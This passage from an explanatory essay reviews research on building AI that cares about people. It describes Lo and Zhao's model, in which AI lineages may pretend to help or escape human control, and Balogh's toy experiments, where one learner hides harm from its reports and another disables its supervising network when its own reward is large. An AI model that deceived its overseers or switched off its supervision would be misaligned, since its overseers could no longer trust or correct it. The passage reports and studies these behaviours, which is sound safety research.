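rB ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy taking the place of relatedness. The comparison is a little misleading, because the benefit in Hamilton's rule goes to whoever receives the help, while here it goes to the helper. This makes the condition closer to reciprocity than to kin selection.

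It also qualifies the paper's main conclusion, that alignment lasts only while AI depends on people. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 5%, a reward of 6.25% is enough to make helping the better strategy, even for a lineage that can repair itself. Dependence on repairs is essential only where rewards don't cover the cost. But people would have to keep rewarding AI systems as they multiplied, and keep checking which ones deserved it. Checking takes effort and benefits everyone, including people who don't check, so selection could also favour them.

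Punishing unhelpful systems also has problems, because a penalty can be too small or too large to favor genuine helpfulness. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. Genuine helpfulness is then the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. A smaller penalty favors open unhelpfulness, and a larger one favors pretending. Pretending gains the advantage because people sometimes punish genuinely helpful systems by mistake but never punish successful pretenders.

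Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values. Their model leaves out the companies that decide which systems to train and sell, and it covers only behaviour. A lineage that helps people because they repair it would not care about them in the way Hinton wants, which is to keep caring after they have nothing left to offer.

### A network that learns to bring water

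Balogh's paper addresses Hinton's proposal more directly. Hinton had said in November 2025 that work on it had not really begun. Balogh argues that a network must first be a child, so one network, the "mother", trains another to care about third parties. Balogh asks whether that care survives once the mother is gone.

The setting is a tiny simulated world in which people sometimes ask for water. The learner must bring it within two steps, but it also earns a reward for a task of its own. The water may be poisoned, in which case the learner can spend a step replacing it. Care has three parts:

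- **A fixed list of harms.** Relief or no harm scores 1, a missed request 0.2 and poisoning 0. The learner cannot change these scores.
- **A measure of acceptability.** Each action gets 1 minus the smallest harm that the learner can still guarantee not to exceed after taking it.
- **A veto.** The learner may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the best available if none does. Its own reward decides among those.

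Suppose someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and the learner has two steps left. If the learner carries on with its own task, it does no harm yet, but it won't have time to replace the water and then serve it, so carrying on scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed.

A veto is necessary because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. In this world, the learner receives thanks worth 3 for serving someone. If the penalty for harm is 1,000, the learner will still choose harm over serving someone once its own task is worth more than 1,003.

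If the learner proposes something harmful during training, its attempt ends without reward and the mother does the right thing instead. The learner also trains its measure to match her judgements. In the main test, it trained with two people, lost its mother after 16 updates and then entered a world with four people, where the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. Harm stayed at the lowest possible level in all five runs.

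How the learner represented people made a large difference. One that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed a new person, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases, a little like a ewe that has bonded with one lamb. One that processed everyone the same way served new people correctly at once, but it did not learn this equal treatment on its own, because Balogh had built it into the network.

A second experiment tested whether care survives further learning. Balogh trained networks to blur the difference between harmless and harmful speech. To protect a network's earlier judgements, Balogh accepted a change only if the network could still make all of them with a safe margin. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Without protection, two of the three networks came to forbid every action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech. The protected networks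 made exactly the same choices as a hand-programmed safety check, so the experiment's contribution is to show that a network can learn such a check and keep it.

In another test, Balogh gave the learner a way to hide what had happened to the person waiting. A learner trained on reports hid this almost constantly and caused 22 times as much harm as was unavoidable, though the reports showed none. A learner trained on the person's actual state did not use hiding to cause harm, but this safeguard would also fail if a system could fake the relief itself.

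When the learner had a switch that disabled its mother, the network supervising it, it used the switch if thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. Its care extended to the thirsty people but not to its supervisor, which is worrying if people are meant to be both the ones it cares for and the ones in charge.

The toy setting leaves out most of what makes care difficult. Balogh gave the learner the list of harms, a correct model of each action's consequences, and a code identifying who needed what. Balogh left the problem of understanding the same need in different words for later work. Even small additions broke the original code. When two people could ask at once, it registered only one of them. With two steps left, just enough to serve both, the learner's measure still rated it safe to spend one on its own task.

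The learner was never more capable than its mother, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would choose to keep the veto. Hinton's hope that caring systems won't want to stop caring therefore remains untested. The design is also closer to LeCun's hardwired limits than to a maternal instinct, because the learner still optimizes only for its own reward and the veto blocks harmful ways of getting it.

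### Care that keeps people dependent

Even an AI that did care could be bad for people. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people let machines do so much that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose the more basic ability to care about anything. He draws on the writer Brian Christian, who suggests powerful AI carers might in effect spoil us.

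Rousse distinguishes caring from catering, or giving people whatever they ask for. He worries that if an AI drafts our arguments, picks our options and arranges our dealings with one another, we will get less practice at working out what matters to us, committing to it and keeping promises. He follows the psychologist Alison Gopnik in holding that a good carer helps the other person become independent.

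This is a particular problem for Hinton's comparison, because most animal mothers stop caring for their young once the young can feed themselves. People would not grow up to match a superintelligent carer, so its care would have no such end.

An AI that tried to avoid spoiling people would sometimes have to do as parents do and refuse them things they want, for their own good. That could easily violate the human agency that Li wants to protect. Rousse says that ethical care must respect autonomy and avoid domination, but doesn't say what a carer should do when someone freely chooses to be catered to.

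His paper is a philosophical argument and contains no data on whether AI has this effect. Researchers could test part of it by giving some people a system that writes their arguments for them and others a system that only asks them questions. Months later, they could compare how well people in the two groups explain and defend, without help, what they want.
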